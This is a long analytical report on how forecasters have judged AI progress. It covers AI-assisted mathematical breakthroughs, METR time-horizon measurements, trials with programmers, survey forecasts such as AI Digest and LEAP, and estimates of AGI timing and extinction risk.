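In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A million points in a row, each one unit from the next, make 999,999 such pairs. A 1,000 by 1,000 square grid with the same spacing makes 1,998,000. A rescaled grid does better for very large n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could improve on it by much. Specifically, he conjectured that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would be below n to the power 1 + ε once n is large enough.

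OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an unreleased model had disproved this conjecture. Its proof gives, for infinitely many values of n, an arrangement of n points with at least n to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, the number of pairs given by the formula exceeds the 2n pairs of an ordinary grid only above about 3 × 10²¹ points, but the conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit.

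Erdős's grid can be described with the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems, whose extra symmetries create many more differences of length one. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified proof that they checked themselves. They say one new idea was to use increasingly complex number systems, where earlier work had kept a single system fixed. Most of the other tools were already in the literature.

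Problems in MATH also require a solver to pick the right known method and apply it without error. The model did this over a far longer argument, using tools from a field that few people had connected to the question. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. The result is therefore limited evidence of originality, which MATH doesn't test either. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, so one success doesn't show how often it succeeds.

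### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone within a small region around any point. The Jacobian conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map can undo the original map everywhere.

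In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables that meets the condition but can't be undone. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with proof software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. How much the model did unaided is therefore less clear than in the unit distance case.

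Anyone can check such a map by calculating its Jacobian determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output, but finding the map is hard. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao thought that brute force would have been very unlikely to succeed. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post from the same week, describes asking Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude answered that the conjecture was still open, so it evidently hadn't learned of a counterexample in training.

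### Linear programming

Linear programming means finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest diet that meets every nutritional requirement. The permitted plans form a many-sided shape, usually in many dimensions, and if a best plan exists, there is normally one at a corner. A standard method moves along the edges from corner to corner until it can't improve the plan any further, so it matters how far apart two corners can be.

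Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* traces the problem to Hirsch, who asked whether a path of at most n − d edges always joins any two corners of a shape with n faces in d dimensions. For a cube, which has six faces in three dimensions, this limit is three edges, the distance between opposite corners. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a shape that needs 5% more than n − d edges. Researchers then asked whether some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, would be a large enough limit for every shape.

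In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no polynomial is enough. It also released an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. Huiberts calls these the two big open problems in optimization.

Several mathematicians had pointed out that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been richer than a counterexample, which needs only one successful construction. That objection to the earlier results does not apply to the algorithm, because an algorithm has to be proved to work on every linear programme. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, writes of major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics.

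Some of the output has contained mistakes. OpenAI released a large batch of results on 6 October, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised another 14, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But memorising a test could not have produced the correct results, which are far harder than anything in MATH.

### How METR measures a time horizon

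Mathematics suits AI unusually well because developers can check the answers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, covers a wider range of technical work with a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR keeps some of them private, which makes contamination less likely. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). For some tasks, METR relies on an expert's estimate instead.

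Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the time humans take. For a hypothetical model, the chance of success on a task that takes humans t minutes might be 1/(1 + t/120). That is 50% at 120 minutes, 80% at 30 minutes and 20% at 480 minutes, so the model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of half an hour.

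A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

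### The trend in time horizons

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest 50% time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

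The 80% horizon is shorter and easier to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best model had reached an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours by 20 April 2026, and that METR put Claude Mythos Preview's at 3 hours 6 minutes the next month.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so a tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much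 easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse where success depends on judgment. METR's staff didn't find any AI-designed evaluation useful.

### Success rates on real research work

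METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs depend on colleagues, unwritten knowledge and changing goals. OpenAI has estimated how often its agents finish, without human intervention, the tasks its researchers delegate to them.

| Time a human would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. Results vary a good deal by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

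A logistic curve through the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 50% horizon is less than a fifth of what METR had measured for Claude Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap at 80% success, where horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI.

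That ratio probably exaggerates the difference in ability. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations, and some delegated tasks may be impossible or badly described. If more than a fifth were, even a perfect system would never reach 80%. But the gap at 50%, though smaller, is still large, which is good evidence that a benchmark horizon overstates how much ordinary work a model can take over.

Everyday organising shows a similar gap. When Planned Obsolescence reviewed its 2026 predictions in August, AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of them, but there was no known case of an AI planning a wedding from start to finish, and it was unclear whether one could manage a child's birthday party.

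### Trials with programmers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps experienced open-source developers get work done. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

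| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later results point towards a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable and the measured speed-up probably too low, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. If AI saves 10% of the time on ten tasks and 80% on five others of the same length, the average saving is 33%, but if the developer holds back those five, the trial would measure only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

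Newer evidence from AI companies suggests larger gains. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had at least doubled what a researcher there achieves, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. This indicates how much they value the agents but doesn't measure job losses.

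### Capability and economic effect

Economic effects have lagged test scores. AI scored close to the maximum on MATH in 2024, but in 2025 the first trial found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with it. The strongest reports of higher output in 2026 come from companies that build AI. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, far below the 15% that the tournament's survey used to define transformative AI.

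This doesn't yet vindicate anyone, because both groups thought such growth unlikely even by 2070. The tournament's economic questions resolve in 2030.

People who agree about AI's capability can still disagree about its effects. In a 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. If AI could outdo human researchers on month-long projects, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. But the experts' median for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups were asked to assume that the threefold acceleration had happened.

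The tournament's forecasters misjudged AI's capability, at least in mathematics, where it has since solved problems that no amount of test practice could have covered. It is still unknown whether they misjudged AI's economic effect, but they clearly misjudged one economic input, the amount that companies would spend on training a model.

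## How forecasters have revised their views since 2023

By 2025, forecasters had seen language models far exceed the 2022 predictions. They could respond by raising their forecasts for the next year or two, by predicting much more powerful AI sooner, or both. Forecasters can improve their predictions of next year's test scores by extrapolating from the latest ones, without changing their minds about what AI will do by 2070.

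### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers how far AI would get by the end of 2025, and kept the answers of 421 people. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and that four-fifths of those had five years of experience or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

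Five of the questions were about benchmarks. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, a model scores 0 if it matches the code it starts with and 1 if it matches a reference score set by human experts.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
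| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The medians were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. That is a much better record than the tournament's. The RE-Bench result may make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

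The forecasters' success on FrontierMath depends on when they answered. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the median forecast from before the announcement was below 24%, so o3 had passed it a year early. If the overall median of 40% covers everyone, the median among people who answered after the announcement must have been at least 40%. The tournament's superforecasters had likewise raised their MATH forecasts after learning about Minerva, but they could have looked Minerva up earlier, while the survey's early respondents had no way to know about o3.

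The Cybench forecasts also started from the wrong figure. AI Digest told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. Adding that to the correct record gives 72%, which halves the forecast's error. Many respondents also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny.

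Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Some argued that companies tune their models for this benchmark, and others argued that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI found both arguments sound and could not fully explain why the score stopped at 80.9%.

These respondents' results show that a crowd can forecast benchmark scores without consistently underestimating progress, but not that superforecasters have improved. The respondents were forecasting one year ahead, which is easier than forecasting 26 months ahead as the tournament's participants did, and they followed AI closely enough to answer a survey about it.

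Respondents' long-run views were again only weakly related to their accuracy. Those who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 made higher forecasts than the others, but were about equally accurate. Those who gave later dates were slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Revenue, public concern and biological risk

The same people did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion.

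An outdated starting figure explains part of this error too. AI Digest gave a total of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's August 2024 revenue, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. Revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.8, so even well-informed respondents who were optimistic about AI underestimated how fast customers would start paying for it.

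Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Respondents also predicted changes in the risk ratings that OpenAI gave its own models. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would do the same, and both rose. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, but Epoch AI counts this as having happened. Deciding this took some judgment, because OpenAI replaced the rating system in April 2025 and AI Digest at first expected the question to have no answer. Epoch AI counts it because GPT-5.2 seems to meet the old definition of high, which includes giving meaningful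 help to someone with only basic training in a relevant field.

Many respondents had argued that a model would struggle to invent a truly new threat. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that but overlooked how a model could help non-experts with known threats. It cites a 2025 study of biological risk in which superforecasters and biology experts also drastically underestimated such help. Specialists seem to have had no advantage over generalists on this subject.

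### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, FRI started a more systematic survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions experts, superforecasters and the general public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). FRI plans to continue it until 2028, so it can follow how the same people change their minds and check which of them were right.

At its launch, the LEAP panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 specialists in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, and 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The tournament had far fewer AI specialists, and its recruitment favoured people already concerned about existential risk, so its experts' forecasts may differ from those of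 LEAP's experts even if nobody changed their mind.

### Forecasts of the 80% time horizon

In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's measure by the end of 2026. An 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

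On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This meant that more than four-fifths of the expected rise had happened in under three weeks, with almost eight months left.

The panelists probably extended the long-run trend, a doubling about every seven months, and do not seem to have assumed a slowdown in 2026. At that pace, the record of 1.5 hours on 20 April would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters predicted. But the record jumped soon after 20 April, and the same trend starting from METR's figure of 8 May gives about 6.7 hours.

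The model behind the jump probably already existed when the survey opened, as GPT-4 did when the tournament closed. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model after getting access to it, and publishes some results much later.

The longer-range forecasts of the horizon fit the trend less well. The median expert expected a model to reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Even from the old record of 1.5 hours, doubling every seven months leads to eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts' forecasts of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2030 imply a doubling time of about three years, while the superforecasters' answers imply 10 to 20 months. Both groups therefore expected the trend to slow soon, an expectation that also made the superforecasters' 2022 MMLU forecast less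 accurate. Here, though, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did.

In August 2026, METR's list of horizons still had no figures for models newer than Claude Mythos Preview, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR moved to a new set of tasks in November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The final value may therefore depend on the method as well as the models. ErnestScribbler calculated that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. That adjustment alone would put Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours or more, above all three medians.

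Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, had a similar experience with the 50% horizon. In January 2026, the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, after METR published an uncertain estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

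### A Millennium Prize Problem

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts gave the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. They answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Victoria Bazir's summary gives their forecast as 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

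It happened 14 months later, in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is on the list. Linford (2026) reports in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* that volunteers certified the proof within a day, after dozens of people had run its 17 million lines through proof-checking software.

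If the chance had been the same every month, a forecast of 20% by the end of 2030 would imply about 5% by November 2026. Most experts presumably thought the event was more likely in the later years, so their chance for the first 14 months would be even lower. A single event with a probability of 5% doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but as with the tournament's forecasts of the Olympiad gold medal, well-informed people expected AI to take much longer to master a kind of mathematics than it did.

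### Forecasts of AI forecasters

LEAP has also asked when AI would forecast better than superforecasters. FRI runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to surpass superforecasters on this benchmark by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. FRI published these answers in February 2026.

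Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from a company called Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. In February, superforecasters had been almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on those questions. The panel's dates could still prove right, because parity falls short of outperforming superforecasters, but even 2028 now looks late.

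Good Judgment objected to FRI's description of superforecasters as the most "bullish" group. Many of those who gave an early date had added that passing the mark would mean little. AI systems now answer different questions from those superforecasters answered in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. FRI also tests many systems every two weeks, so one of them has a good chance of passing by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services, but FRI itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age.

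A separate contest avoids the problem of the old baseline, because people and AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in summer 2026.

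Some forecasters have changed their minds as a result. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close to doing so, partly because they have solved important open problems in mathematics, which he had thought they couldn't do. He has been working with an AI forecasting company, so he too has a stake in whether they succeed.

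### Expected impact by 2040

FRI has asked one long-run question twice, which shows how individuals' views have changed. Panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

Each panelist divided 100% among the levels, and FRI calculated the weighted average, or expected level. For example, someone who gives 10% to level 6, 30% to level 7, 35% to level 8, 20% to level 9 and 5% to level 10 has an expected level of 7.8.

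The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers that people, including 264 experts and superforecasters, gave in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, closing roughly half the gap between the two groups. The outcome they most often chose as likeliest was "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026, when 43% picked it. Among all 2026 respondents, the two groups gave almost the same probabilities. Experts put 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10, and superforecasters put 23% and 8.5%.

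FRI compared the same people, so the change can't come from new members joining the panel, but it was modest. Only 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one. The averages also treat the levels as evenly spaced, though the gap between credit cards and electricity may be much smaller than that between agriculture and the rise of humans.

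### What the 2022 participants said about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, and FRI used several tests of advanced AI in 2022. One tournament question asked participants for the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent machines, would affirm that AGI exists. Another asked when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play. The survey at the end of the tournament, which offered no reward for accuracy, asked about both AGI and transformative AI.

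Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports the medians.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Date of a system that meets the four conditions | 2060 | 2046 |
| AGI by 2070 (survey) | 13% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 (survey) | 3.8% | 15% |

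The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. This definition seems to include physical work, so it is hard to meet.

The superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile. Linear interpolation between their figures for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42% chance of Bostrom affirming AGI by 2070, more than three times the 13% they gave in the survey. Perhaps they expected Bostrom to accept something less than full replacement of human labour as AGI. But their survey answers were also inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. Many respondents evidently had no settled view, so a change in wording could change their answers a great deal.

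Hadshar found that the forecasts of the five AI specialists who answered the question about Bostrom became more spread out during the tournament, while the superforecasters' converged. Twenty-three AI specialists answered the survey.

### AGI dates in 2026

For the spring 2026 survey, FRI defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of economically valuable tasks. The system could cost up to five times as much as human labour and still qualify. Panelists gave the probability that a majority of the LEAP panel would agree that such a system exists before 2100, and then the year they expected this to happen, if it does.

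The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave it a probability of 80%. Assuming it happens this century, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

People often quote such dates without the condition that AGI arrives this century. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, then its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is about 40%. By the same rough calculation, the experts' overall probability doesn't reach 50% until about 2057, and the superforecasters' is about 40% by 2047.

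| Question | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AGI by about mid-century | 20.5% by 2050 | About 40% by 2047 |
| All experts, AGI by 2050 | 45.5% | About 40% |

The 2022 figures are for the question about Bostrom, which is the closest match because it requires somebody to judge that AGI exists. Superforecasters seem to have roughly doubled their probability since then, while experts kept theirs about the same. The experts' probability may be unchanged only because LEAP's economists and policy specialists are more cautious than the people who joined a tournament on existential risk.

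The superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2070 appears to have risen much more, from 13% to the 40% or more implied by their 2026 answers. But LEAP's definition makes AGI easier to reach, because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. In 2022, the same superforecasters' answers differed by about as much from one question to another. The best evidence that superforecasters have changed their views is still the impact scale, where FRI asked the same people the same question twice.

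FRI finished this survey in May 2026, before AI helped refute the Jacobian conjecture and prove the Riemann hypothesis. Panelists might well give earlier dates now.

### Criticism of LEAP's three scenarios

One of LEAP's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. FRI at first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

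FRI had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Critics pointed out that this isn't the same as asking for each scenario's probability. Suppose one expert is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both might answer 23%, but the first thinks there is no chance that a majority will choose it.

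FRI accepted the point and changed the wording of its report in late 2025. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. FRI had asked about the panel's future opinion so that it could reward accurate answers to a question with no objective outcome. The later AGI question also relies on the panel's judgment, but FRI asked for the probability of a majority, so the answers are real probabilities.

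A second objection was that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours, and some household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less had no separate option, and labelling such a future "slow" could make rapid progress seem more normal. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. This disagreement about current AI is a reason for caution, because panelists could choose the same scenario while expecting different amounts of change.

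### Other forecasters' revisions

In 2023 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT, many forecasters outside LEAP moved their dates for AGI earlier, and in 2025 several moved them later. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), for example, judges AGI before 2029 substantially less likely than it had seemed before, because progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. A 50% time horizon of eight hours had seemed possible by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

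In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates earlier, reversing their 2025 shift to later dates. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026, in *"I was seriously wrong"*, that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Sentinel's new date is almost two decades earlier than the LEAP superforecasters' median for AGI, although "superhuman" sounds like a higher standard. Different definitions and the months between the two forecasts may explain some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it. Groups that specialise in AI or emerging risks probably attract people who already expect fast change, as the AI Digest survey did.

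### Extinction estimates since 2022

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the tournament's extinction question with the 2022 participants, so the groups' latest published estimates are still 0.38% and 3% by 2100. FRI usually studies AI risks in separate projects so that it can recruit people who know the particular danger, but it plans to include some risk questions in later LEAP surveys.

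The small pilot survey by METR and FRI in 2025 comes closest to an updated forecast of AI's dangers, but it did not ask about extinction. The experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. Both groups then considered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters doubted that faster AI progress would cause such a disaster, citing technical and physical barriers and people's ability to intervene. The survey can't show whether their view of the danger has changed, because it has no earlier answers from the same people for comparison.

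The higher ratings on the impact scale don't show whether forecasters expect AI's effects to be good, because the scale ranks only how much AI will matter. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

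## Whether the record should lower trust in small extinction estimates

The superforecasters gave low probabilities to all four AI results, and they also put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.38%. If they were wrong about how fast AI would improve, their estimate of the danger may be too low as well. The argument has four steps:

1. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress.
2. Their low extinction estimates depend partly on an expectation of slow progress.
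3. Anyone who corrects the forecast of progress should therefore raise the extinction estimate.
4. The AI experts forecast progress better, so their extinction estimate of 3% deserves more weight.

The tournament's results support the claim about progress, at least for language models' test scores and the cost of training. The other steps need separate evidence, because the extinction forecasts for 2100 have no outcome yet.

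Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of FRI, accepts only part of the argument. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, he writes that both groups' accuracy on AI capabilities has underwhelmed him, but that the evidence is less clear for forecasts of AI's adoption, social effects and risks. One reader replied that the superforecasters' extinction estimate was "ludicrous" and that nobody should base decisions on it. The reader gave the estimate as 1%, which was the superforecasters' figure for extinction from all causes. Michael Dickens, in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x risk*, distrusts the experts' estimate as well. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50%, though he calls his numbers poorly thought out.

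The reader's objection assumes that the risk is high, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that. The test results could be more persuasive, because people on both sides can check them.

### Whether the low estimates depend on slow progress

The tournament's teams wrote summaries of their members' arguments about extinction. According to Hadshar, a central disagreement was whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time. Some forecasters thought it would need new breakthroughs, or pointed out that people had long forecast advanced AI badly, but faster progress weakens these arguments.

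An AI's high score on MATH has little bearing on the other central disagreement, which was whether an advanced AI would have any practical way to kill everyone. Doubters argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Some also expected governments to regulate AI successfully, or people to keep it away from critical systems.

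In the survey after the tournament, FRI also asked participants to assume that AGI or transformative AI, as the survey defined them, had arrived by 2070.

| Probability of human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% |

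The figures in the top row are lower than 0.38% and 3% because they cover only the people who answered the survey. Superforecasters in this group more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed AGI by 2070, so their low figure depends partly on doubt that AGI will arrive. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption, six times with it, and three times when both groups assumed transformative AI instead. Different expectations of progress therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

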